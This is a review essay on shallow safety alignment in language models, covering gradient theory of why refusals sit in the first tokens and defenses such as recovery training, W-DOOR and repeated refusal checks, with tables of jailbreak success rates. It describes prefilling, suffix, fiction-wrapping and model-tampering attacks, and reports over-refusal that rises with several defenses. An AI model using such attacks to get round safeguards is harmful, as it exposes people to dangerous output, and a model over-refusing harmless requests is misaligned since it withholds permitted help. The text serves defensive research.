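Average harm has fallen by more than 80%, but responses that start by complying are as dangerous as before, and they now rarely come up in training. A batch of 64 responses to such requests has about a 6% chance of containing at least one. Only one in twenty compliant starts turns out harmless, so the model would recover from a compliant start about once in 20,000 responses.

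The gradient for what follows an opening can be small either because the outcome barely varies once the opening is in place or because the model rarely writes that opening. Young's horizon is the extreme case of the first reason. Razin, Zhou and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for whole responses in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023). They showed that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes as the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses goes to zero, even when the average reward is far from the best possible.

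In the two-branch example, however, the outcome after compliance is still uncertain. Its variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, more than twice the 0.0196 that remains after a refusal. Training has not changed the variance after compliance. The compliant branch's contribution fell a hundredfold because the probability of reaching it fell a hundredfold. Qi and colleagues made this argument in prose, and it does not depend on a harm horizon.

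Their prefilling results suggest that rarity matters more in real models too. If Llama-2-7B-Chat's 42.1% rate after five supplied tokens held for each request separately, the variance of the outcome would be 0.244, close to the maximum of 0.25. The variance would be lower if some requests nearly always succeeded and others nearly always failed, but five tokens clearly don't determine the outcome in general. A response that begins by agreeing to help is not yet harmful, and a model with softmax outputs always gives some probability to refusing later. The zero-gradient theorem applies exactly only when no later token could change the verdict, for instance because the dangerous instructions are already complete.

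The table also shows that harm information depends on the current model as well as on the text. At 0.999, the first token carries only about 4% of the variance, and most of the rest concerns responses that open with a refusal but then turn harmful. By Young's measure, then, successful training on the first token moves most of the remaining signal to later tokens, though nearly all of it to those in responses that open with a refusal, which were already fairly safe.

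### Confident predictions teach little

The zero-gradient theorem doesn't apply to SFT, because SFT raises the probability of refusals that someone else wrote, and each token in those refusals has a gradient whether or not it affects harm. Lyu and colleagues' argument covers both SFT and DPO.

The argument starts from a property called autoregressive consistency, which means that far enough into a response, the model predicts each next token with near certainty. Formally, a model has this property on a set of responses if, for any tolerance ε, there is a position after which it gives every next token in the response a probability above 1 − ε. The argument assumes that the base model, before any safety training, has this property on both harmful answers and refusals.

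The derivation then has four steps.

1. If one token has probability p, the derivatives of all the next-token probabilities with respect to all the logits have a combined squared size of at most 1 − p². For p above 1 − ε, this is less than 2ε.
2. If the logits respond to the parameters at a rate of at most C, the probabilities respond at a rate of at most C√(2ε).
3. The losses contain log-probabilities, and the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. A late token therefore contributes less than C√(2ε) / (1 − ε).
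4. A small training step leaves late tokens almost as predictable as before, so the argument can start again with a slightly larger ε.

Repeating the last step gives their theorem that, after a fixed number of training steps, the model's late predictions are still within a chosen distance of the base model's. The proof requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of training steps, which limits how far the parameters can move in total. The theorem therefore doesn't establish what much longer training would do.

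Lyu and colleagues measured how confident base models are in the next token on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off at around 0.5, far from certainty, for refusals and harmful answers alike. They describe the result as support for a soft version of the assumption, "not as a literal verification".

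With ε = 0.5, the bound is 2C, which excludes nothing. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the logits as the model's distribution minus the target distribution. The length of that difference can never exceed √2, or about 1.41, even when the model assigns the target token zero probability, so it always falls below a limit of 2.

The exact gradient scales with 1 − p, so a late token with probability 0.5 still gets about half the push of a very unlikely opening word, and there are many more late tokens. This is consistent with early tokens changing most, but it doesn't explain why later ones would hardly change.

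Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where a sentence can continue in many equivalent ways. That seems right, and their account might still hold, because much of the remaining gradient on a late refusal token may concern phrasing, such as whether "request" or "question" comes next, rather than whether to refuse. The theorem can't establish this, though, because it deals with the probabilities of exact tokens.

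A refusal also doesn't always stay consistent, since a short harmful passage in the middle can redirect it. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) simplifies this by modeling a safe response as a chain of states in which refusal is absorbing, meaning that the response never leaves the refusal state.

### Does the standard objective rule out depth?

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well the optimization works, and that a shallow solution is optimal when harm has a short horizon. The condition about the horizon matters a lot. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective:

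P*(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends only on the reward. In the two-branch example, if a harmless response has reward 0 and a harmful one has reward −1, setting β ≈ 0.145 makes every harmful response 1,000 times less likely relative to the harmless ones. The optimal model then starts to comply with probability 0.006 instead of 0.1, and the probability of harm once it has complied falls from 0.95 to 0.019. The optimum is deep in this case because complying did not always lead to harm in the reference model.

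The objective barely rewards that depth, however. A model that left the compliant branch unchanged but was otherwise ideal would still achieve more than 99% of the possible improvement. Training on a finite number of samples is unlikely to find the rest. In effect, Young concludes that standard reinforcement learning permits deep alignment but provides almost no reward for learning it.

The theorem applies less directly to DPO, because the score function averages to zero only over tokens the model itself samples, and DPO usually trains on fixed pairs. When the rejected response is a full harmful answer, every token in it gets a negative weight, even if the model would never have written the opening.

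Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide some evidence in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that this reaches late tokens. They used DPO to train three models, whose safety behavior had been removed, on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. Their method, Staged-Competence, keeps the DPO loss but sorts the pairs from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the model's reply before this training already resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages, and the model at the end of each stage becomes the reference model for the next.

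Kumar and colleagues measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, the average drop was 3.3 with ordinary DPO, which makes a token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with Staged-Competence. The success rate of prefilling attacks also fell.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
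| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Over-refusal stayed near zero on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The results are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Young's claim, since even ordinary DPO gave the models some ability to recover, and a better training schedule gave them more. They are compatible with Young's weaker claim that deeper changes require more divergence from the base model, because updating the reference between stages resets the penalty and lets the model move further from its starting point. However, Kumar and colleagues tested the drop in log-probability on responses from the same dataset as the training pairs, and making an unsafe token unlikely does not necessarily make a refusal likely.

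### Late changes that may not help

Young's main result about where training converges assumes that each position has its own parameters. An appendix considers transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, in which all positions share the same parameters. Updates caused by early tokens then also shift predictions at later positions, so the KL divergence past the harm horizon can be above zero. Young argues that these late changes are incidental, so the aligned model should differ from the base model at those positions without being more likely to recover from a harmful opening.

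The prediction is useful because researchers can test it by measuring KL divergence and the probability of recovery at the same positions. It also gives them a reason not to assume that late divergence means a deep change. But the prediction does not follow from the proof, which shows only that late changes are uncorrelated with expected harm. Expected harm is constant past the horizon, so any change there would be uncorrelated with it, including a large increase in refusals. Training that makes "I cannot" more likely at the start could well make it somewhat more likely everywhere.

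Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B fit the first half of the prediction. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that the KL divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. Supplying a four-token opening still produced harmful output in 47.5% of cases.

Another experiment in the same paper counts somewhat against the idea that the differences after the opening have nothing to do with safety. While the aligned model was generating, Bach and colleagues penalized every token that the base model favored more than the aligned model did, which exaggerated whatever difference training had made. The success rate of the four-token attack dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within one or two points of where they had been. Exaggerating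 the later differences should not have helped so much if they were irrelevant to safety. Four tokens is still close to the start, though, and the harmless continuations may have begun there.

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow training to gradients that weaken with position because later tokens depend on longer contexts. This explanation is less convincing than the other two, because a transformer passes every position through the same number of layers, and the loss applies to the two-hundredth token as directly as to the first. Their KL measurements show where the finished models differ, but those differences could have other causes.

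### A penalty for failing to recover

If the standard objective gives no reason to recover, one can add a reason. Young's proposed objective is to minimize

λ × average harm + μ × Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × Fₜ + total KL divergence from the base model

Fₜ is the probability that the model fails to produce a recovery token, such as the start of a refusal, at position t. Training computes it on harmful openings from a fixed collection. The penalty's strength is μ. The factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make the penalty weaker at later positions.

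Past the harm horizon, and with both the penalty and the KL term computed on the same openings, the solution is simple. If the base model recovers with probability p₀, the optimal model recovers with probability

σ(log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + μγᵗ⁻¹)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. With an added amount of 5, a recovery probability of 1% becomes 60%. If the base model recovers only once in a million times, it takes about 13.8 to reach 50%.

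Keeping γ at 1 protects every position equally, but the total divergence from the base model then grows without limit as responses get longer, which may reduce the model's fluency or knowledge. With γ below 1, the total divergence stays finite, but the protection fades at later positions. At γ = 0.98, for example, doubling μ extends the protection by only about 34 tokens.

According to an appendix, the penalty has more influence on openings the model rarely writes. The KL term is averaged over the model's own output, while the penalty is averaged over the fixed collection. If an opening is 1,000 times as common in the collection as in the model's output, the penalty therefore counts 1,000 times as much relative to the KL term.

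Young reports no experiments with this objective and lists several limits to the theory. The analysis covers a single fixed prompt, so it does not show whether a model that recovers well on training prompts would also recover on new ones, which is what a rewording test measures. It assumes the harm function is known, whereas real training uses a reward model whose scores may depend mostly on the opening or be wrong on unusual text. It covers only output probabilities, so it may miss depth achieved by methods that act on a model's internal states. Young also notes that breaking off halfway may sometimes be worse than finishing an answer and adding context.

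### Deliberate token weights

Neither paper shows that putting extra weight on chosen tokens makes a change shallow. Both analyze losses that weight every token equally, and neither compares different weightings of the same data. Young reports no experiments. Lyu and colleagues train models, but they vary the partial response after which the model must learn to refuse, and they keep the ordinary SFT loss on the refusal.

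We can guess from the two theories what weights would do. In Young's formula, multiplying a position's term by a weight multiplies Gₜ by the same weight. Gₜ is zero past the horizon, so heavier weights there would add only noise. A heavier weight on the first token does not directly weaken training on later tokens, but the model might reach 0.999 sooner and so stop visiting the compliant branch earlier.

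If Lyu and colleagues are right, loss weights could have more effect, because a large enough weight can make up for a small gradient. But ordinary refusal data contains no compliant openings, so the model would only learn to continue refusals more firmly.

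## Training a model to refuse after a harmful start

Ordinary refusal data contains no harmful openings, so Qi and colleagues tried adding some. Their "safety recovery examples" are responses that start as a harmful answer, break off and turn into a refusal.

### How recovery examples work

Each example comes from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training places the first k tokens of h after the request and raises the probability of the whole refusal from that point on. It mixes these examples with ordinary ones:

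loss = −0.2 × log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − 0.8 × log P(y′ | x′)

Here x′ is a harmless instruction from Alpaca, and y′ is the answer the model gave to it before this training, so the second term preserves the model's everyday behavior. Half the time k is zero, which gives a plain refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests and applied the method to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, because Meta's safety-training pipeline is not public.

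The resulting text is often incoherent because the refusal can start mid-sentence. This is another reason such examples aren't found in text written by people or sampled from the model.

The loss covers only the refusal, so the model is given the harmful opening as context but is not trained to produce it. Every refusal token has a weight of 1, as in plain SFT. Because the method changes which situations the training covers but not the token weights, it is a useful test of the two explanations for shallowness. The gradients are still uneven. By the 1 − p rule, the largest gradient should come from the first word of the refusal, which has a low probability after half a harmful sentence. Recovery training probably still concentrates on a few refusal words, but at up to a hundred new positions.

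### Results on Llama-2 and Llama-3

Qi and colleagues repeated their earlier tests on the retrained model. They also tried suffix attacks, which append machine-optimized text to the request to make the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing. The tests included two more sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 supplied tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
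| 10 supplied tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 supplied tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 supplied tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix attack, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix attack, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The per-token KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, and here the late changes clearly made the model more likely to recover. Performance in ordinary use dropped slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

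The training weakened suffix attacks less than it weakened supplied openings. This may be because the optimized text stays in the request and can keep influencing the model after the first word, while a supplied opening only sets the starting point. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the new model on harmless data, it lost less of its safety than the original did, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals.

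The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the harmful openings and how much from 256 extra requests with refusals. Lyu and colleagues isolated the effect of the openings by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data in two ways, once with plain refusals and once with each refusal placed after 50 tokens of the harmful answer. When they started the answer with 25 harmful tokens, attacks succeeded 75.3% of the time against the first model and 3.8% against the second. The requests, refusals and loss were the same, so the openings must have made the difference. This is strong evidence that poor coverage causes much of the shallowness.

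The recipe also works on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied it with the same settings, and the attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 0.6% with ten supplied tokens and from 68.5% to 0.6% with forty. SafeDecoding, an earlier defense that adjusts only the first couple of tokens, still let through more than 80% of attacks with twenty supplied tokens.

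The recovery-trained model is one part of SafeThinker, a larger system. A small classifier uses the original model's internal state to sort requests into three groups. Clearly harmful requests get a stock refusal, and apparently harmless ones go to the recovery-trained model. For uncertain requests, the original and recovery-trained models choose each token together, and the recovery-trained model takes over when their predictions differ sharply.

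When the attack supplied a harmful opening, the full system did slightly worse than the recovery-trained model alone, giving harmful output in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases. It did better on reworded requests. When the attack hid the request inside layers of fiction, the recovery-trained model gave harmful output in 6.6% of cases, compared with 23% for the original model and none for the full system. Recovery training seems to help with disguised requests, but it does not replace the ability to recognize them. The full system left accuracy on grade-school mathematics unchanged but lowered accuracy on database queries from 97.0% to 92.9%.

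### Longer openings and later positions

Qi and colleagues supplied at most 40 tokens in these tests, well within the 100 that the training covered. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. It refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version refused in at most 1.3%. The recovery-trained model did not over-refuse more than the ordinary version.

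They conclude that recovery training "merely pushes the failure point deeper". After a harmful opening of 500 tokens, the model does fail about half the time, which is far too often for a safeguard. But the training never uses openings longer than 100 tokens, so the refusals at 500 also suggest that the model learned something more general than what to do at particular positions.

Lyu and colleagues changed the position of the harmful text instead of its length. In their second kind of test, the response begins as a refusal and harmful text appears partway through. The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat for both kinds of test.

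| Training | Opening, 25 tokens | Opening, 100 tokens | Mid-response, 25 tokens | Mid-response, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after the worst of 32 positions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on harmful openings worked less well when the harmful text came later in a response. With 25-token spans, the rate was nearly five times as high in the middle of a response as at the start. Lyu and colleagues describe this as poor transfer, which seems a little harsh, because the model had not been trained on harmful text in the middle of a refusal, yet its rate fell from 76.6% to 18.4%.

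The last row shows their own method, adversarial safety alignment. It borrows from adversarial training, in which a model learns from the most damaging inputs that a search can find. For each request, the method picks 32 random positions in the refusal and places 50 harmful tokens at each. It then scores every resulting partial response:

Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token that the current model gives to the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for whichever of four stock refusals is most likely under the model. A high Φ means that the model gives the harmful continuation a much higher probability per token than a refusal. The method takes the position with the highest Φ and trains the model to give the original refusal from there, with the ordinary SFT loss. It repeats the search as the model changes, so training keeps targeting the position where the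 model is currently weakest.

This cut the mid-response rate to 2.7% with 25-token spans and 5.9% with 100-token spans. The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B, with rates of 1.9% and 10.4%, compared with 18.3% and 35.3% after training on openings.

The method did not consistently improve results on harmful openings. It did about as well as training on openings for Llama-2 but worse for Gemma-2-9B, where the rate with 25-token openings was 13.8%, compared with 7.1% for training on openings. The Gemma result looks like the same coverage problem in reverse, since the 32 random positions rarely include the start of the response.

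It is also unclear how much the search for the worst position matters, because the main comparison has no version that trains on one random position. The improvement may come mostly from varying the position. Lyu and colleagues present the method only as a first approximation.

### Harmful starts from the model's own reasoning

The harmful starts described so far all came from a fixed collection. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can also practice recovering partway through that reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) uses another model to write the beginning of the reasoning, and the trained model must override it to get a reward. The supplied reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. Including harmless requests is a sensible precaution, because a model that only learned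 to switch to refusing would get no reward on them. The recovery behavior carried over to ordinary use, where the model writes all of its own reasoning.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, object that reasoning from another model covers only a narrow part of what can go wrong. It also differs from the trained model's own mistakes, which change during training. Their method therefore collects the model's own failures. A separate guard model labels each token of the reasoning as it appears. If it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the method cuts the reasoning just after the first unsafe token and stores the fragment up to that point. Later training runs start from these fragments, and the model earns a reward if its final answer is safe. Once the store is full, the method discards the oldest fragments.

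In the two-branch example, the trained model reached the compliant branch only once in 1,000 responses. Replaying stored failures avoids this problem by starting the model on that branch every time.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that three reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters became more robust, especially against unfamiliar kinds of attack, without getting worse at mathematics or over-refusing more often. Their approach qualifies the claim that a model's own samples cannot supply recovery examples, because these models still produced unsafe reasoning often enough to learn from. But training returns to ordinary prompts when the store is empty, so a model that almost never fails would again have few examples to learn from.

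### Keeping the decision in a few tokens

Some researchers accept that a few tokens determine the response and try to control those tokens. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest version in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. They collect a model's refusals, record the first token of each, and force every reply to start with one of those tokens. The model writes the rest as usual, with no retraining. The forced token is nearly always "I", which opened every refusal they sampled from several larger models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

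Across eight kinds of attack, this lowered the average attack success rate from 50.75% to 15.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 11% to 1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But attacks that embed the request in a story, a table or code still succeeded 38% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 46% on Vicuna-7B, an older chat model. In one failure, the model continued the forced "I" into a cheerful sentence about having improved some code, then gave the harmful content.

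"I" is a surprising choice for a refusal token, because it begins helpful replies just as easily. Gu and colleagues believe that it activates safety behavior learned in training. To test this, they forced the model to output the neutral word "Hi" instead. One attack on Vicuna succeeded 88% of the time with no defense, 46% with "Hi" and 6% with a refusal token. Displacing the compliant first word therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the refusal token adds more. It probably returns the model to a familiar point where it can still comply or refuse, but usually refuses a harmful request.

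That remaining freedom keeps the method usable. On Llama-2, forcing one token lowered the score for answer quality by about 1.5%. Forcing two lowered it by 11% with no gain in safety, and forcing four lowered it by 23.5% for a small gain. With one token forced, however, Gemma-2-9B refused 20.8% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 12.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.4% of programming problems, down from 72.0%.

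### A decision after an assessment

*ShallowDefend* trains a model to begin every turn of a conversation by writing an assessment of what the user wants, then a label, either REFUSE or COMPLY, and then its reply. The method is meant to counter attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. The simplest reward needs no judge, because each training conversation is known in advance to be harmful or harmless. The model earns this reward if its last label is correct and a reply follows.

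The table gives the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model | Measure | Original | New format, no training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Safe replies | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
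| Qwen3-8B | Over-refusal | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |

With a judge scoring the replies instead, 92.9% of Llama's replies and 87.6% of Qwen's were safe. Attacks written by people remained the hardest to resist, with 25% to 42% still succeeding, depending on the model and the reward. Over-refusal also increased substantially, so some of the added safety may come from the models refusing anything doubtful more readily.

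Much of the defense depends on the label. When the researchers removed it but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test set, and on human-written attacks it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety less but increased over-refusal. They also trained a version on only the tokens up to and including the label, leaving out the reply. This version was more robust than the one trained on the whole turn, though it refused more harmless requests. Concentrating the training signal on a short stretch of text therefore did not make the change fragile against attacks made through conversation.

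To test whether the label controls the reply, the researchers overwrote it in 104 conversations. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models reply safely every time. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones remained much safer than them, and the Llama model trained with the rule-based reward was almost as safe as it was without the overwrite. Training had therefore also changed how the model replies after a wrong decision.

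The protection was weaker when harmful text appeared after the decision. The researchers forced a REFUSE label and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model held up at first and then declined gradually, while the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained version. *ShallowDefend*'s threat model excludes this attack because it covers only people who can send messages, not those who can write the model's side of the conversation. A concentrated decision can be quite robust against people who can only send messages, but an attacker who can add text after the decision can get around it without changing it.

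### Making the decision again

One way around this is to have the model decide again, during the response, whether to refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues noticed that a model's tendency to refuse is tied to the special tokens that mark the start of its turn, since refusals in training nearly always follow them. Their method pauses the response at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens, inserts these special tokens into a copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If the model refuses, the system stops the response. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original response.

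Without any retraining, this made most well-aligned models refuse more than 95% of the time, however long the supplied harmful text was. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With the repeated check, it refused more than 95% of the time even after 500. A second version replaces the side copy with a simple classifier, which reads the model's internal state at the inserted markers. It caught nearly all harmful responses up to 2,500 tokens long and almost never stopped harmless ones on standard benchmarks. The same kind of classifier did consistently worse when it read the state at the latest ordinary token.

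So even deep into a harmful response, these models still have the information that it is harmful, but they don't normally act on it. This suggests that refusal is shallow less because the models lack knowledge than because refusing is tied to one point in the conversation. Recovery training ties it to more points, and the repeated check recreates the original one.

The repeated check and the forced first token both depend on controlling how the model generates text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch both off, and can also retrain the model. A concentrated safeguard can survive some retraining if the people retraining the model cooperate. Wang and colleagues tested their constraint on fifty refusal words with harmful fine-tuning data that opened with a stock refusal. The HarmBench rate was 5.5%, compared with 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

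For open-weight models, it also matters how refusal is distributed across the network's components. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: plain SFT on refusals, SFT on reasoning that justifies the decision, and preference training. Training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models. But no method met all three goals of keeping refusal from depending on a few fragile components, preserving general ability, and letting developers correct safety behavior with small edits. The first and third goals may conflict, because a behavior that developers can correct with a small edit may be just as easy for someone else to remove.

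## Giving extra weight to the decisive parts of a refusal

Recovery examples change the situations a model trains on but not the weight given to each token. Isolating the effect of the weights requires changing them while keeping the data fixed. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, made the most direct comparison of this kind for refusals. They trained models on recovery examples, then added a penalty on harmful answers, and then also put extra weight on the decisive words of the refusal.

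### From DPO to W-DOOR

Their method grew out of a weakness in DPO. When DPO trains on a refusal r and a harmful answer h, the weight on every token in both responses contains the same factor:

σ(−β × [R(r) − R(h)])

R(y) is again the amount by which training has changed a response's log-probability. The factor shrinks as the gap in R between the two responses grows, regardless of which response's log-probability changed. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of a 200-token harmful answer by 100, or 0.5 per token, without making the refusal any more likely. The factor is then about 11,000 times smaller than at the start, so training on the refusal has practically stopped before the model has learned it.

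Zhao and colleagues' alternative is called DOOR, for Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal. It gives the two responses separate terms. In outline, the loss is

−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) − (2/β) log σ(−β × R(h))

The first term is recovery training, which raises the probability of a refusal after k tokens of a harmful answer. The second comes from negative preference optimization (NPO), a method for making models forget. It gives each token of the harmful answer a weight of −2σ(βR(h)), which starts at −1 and shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the weight is only −0.013 once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 50, so training mostly stops penalizing an answer the model would no longer write. The refusal term's weight doesn't shrink in this way, so the model keeps learning to refuse even after the harmful answer has become unlikely.

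W-DOOR, the weighted version, multiplies the term for each refusal token by

wₜ = (P_aligned(rₜ) / P_ref(rₜ))^(1/τ)

Here P_aligned is the probability that an already aligned model gives to the token, and P_ref is the reference model's. The logarithm of this ratio is the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to the token, so tokens that alignment made much more likely get more weight. The constant τ flattens the weights, and τ = 5 flattens them a great deal.

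| Aligned model | Reference model | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 5 | SFT gradient (1 − p) | Gradient with τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8.00 | 1.52 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

These are the gradients at the start of training, when the model still matches the reference. A token that alignment made eight times as likely gets only about 1.5 times the weight of a neutral one. For a weight of 10, the aligned model would have to assign the token 100,000 times the probability that the reference model does. The 1 − p rule concentrates the signal far more, since it can make one token's gradient hundreds of times larger than another's.

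The weights are also limited by the quality of the aligned model. If that model's refusals are shallow, then partway through a harmful answer it is about as likely to refuse as the reference model. The weight there is close to 1, so W-DOOR reduces to DOOR where extra emphasis would be most useful. An aligned model that sometimes recovers would help more. If it refused at that point with probability 0.5, and the reference model with probability 0.0001, the first refusing word would get a weight of about 5.5.

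### How much the weights add

Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with supplied harmful openings.

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 54.7% |
| DPO | 21.0% |
| SFT with recovery data | 7.1% |
| DOOR, unweighted | 5.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% |

Plain supervised training on recovery data accounts for 47.6 of the 51.3 points of improvement from the original model to W-DOOR, or 93%. The penalty on harmful answers adds 1.6 points and the weights add 2.1. This agrees with the earlier evidence that coverage of bad openings matters most.

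The weights blocked more than a third of the attacks that still succeeded against DOOR, a useful gain if the effect is real. It may not be, because the figures come from single runs without error bars. On a test with 330 requests, the size of HEx-PHI, a gap of 2.1 points would be about seven responses, which chance alone could fairly easily produce. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed might also differ by this much.

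Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that concentrating the signal makes a change shallow, since the extra weight did no visible damage. But a weight of 1.5 is only a weak test of that idea, and the experiment doesn't show what a weight of 50 would do.

The conference summary of *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* also reports that robustness to attacks correlates with how training shifts the models' token distributions and their internal representations of refusal and harmful tokens. This fits the KL measurements after recovery training, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the extra weight, since recovery data alone produces such shifts.

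An outside group has since tried W-DOOR on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, with much less success. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) compares it with a rival method, ABS-Align, on attacks that tamper with the model itself. Refusal-direction ablation, for example, removes a pattern associated with refusing from the model's internal states. Against this attack, W-DOOR improved the safety score by 0.25 and ABS-Align improved it by 0.72. Against another attack, TwinBreak, W-DOOR improved the score by 0.09 and ABS-Align by about 0.50. W-DOOR also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 2% to 9%.

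The comparison favors the group's own method, as such comparisons tend to, though the group tested W-DOOR on only one model to avoid running it with badly tuned settings. The attacks also differ greatly from what W-DOOR trains for. Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening does not particularly encourage it to store that behavior in a way that is hard to remove. The rise in over-refusal is harder to discount, but it is a result of the whole method, and the token weights may have contributed little to it.

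### A new wording is a different problem

When a harmful request is reworded, the model has to recognize the harm in the new wording before any skill at refusing can help. Supplying the opening of the model's reply doesn't add this difficulty, because it leaves the request unchanged.

Suppose a model recognizes 99% of harmful requests when they are put directly but only 60% when they are disguised, and always refuses the ones it recognizes. If someone supplies a harmful opening for its response, it recovers in 40% of the cases it has recognized. Recovery training raises this to 97%, which cuts the success rate of supplied openings on direct requests from 60% to 4%. Disguised requests still succeed 40% of the time, so the first result alone would overstate the improvement in safety.

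Real models may do better than this, because the reply to a disguised request can be plainly harmful even when the request looks innocent. A model that has learned to stop partway might then detect the harm in its reply. The recovery-trained model in SafeThinker suggests that this happens. It resisted requests hidden inside fiction better than the original model did, though its training contained no such disguises. So robustness to harmful openings can carry over to new wordings, but only as far as the model can detect harm in its own text.

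Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that leading models of the time often failed to refuse simple rewordings of requests they otherwise refused. Adding reworded requests to the training data closed the gap but could raise over-refusal. Later work has tried to make refusals generalize more broadly, for example by transferring them between languages or training on the reasons for refusing. Some of this work weights tokens, which allows further comparisons with unweighted training.

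### Carrying refusals into other languages

Many models refuse a harmful request in English but answer it when it is translated into a language with little training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, the student, to match a frozen copy of itself, the teacher. The teacher receives the request in both English and the other language, with an instruction to reason in English before answering. The student receives only the request in the other language. Training pulls the student's next-token distribution towards the teacher's at every position, so the method needs no written refusals.

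In the weighted version, Qin and colleagues multiply the divergence at each position by

wₜ = (1 − Hₜ / log 32) × (1 − P_student(yₜ*))

Hₜ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution over its 32 most likely tokens, and yₜ* is the most likely of these. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and log 32 when all 32 are equally likely. The weight is therefore large where the teacher strongly favors one token and the student gives that token a low probability. Qin and colleagues then rescale the weights to average 1 over the response.

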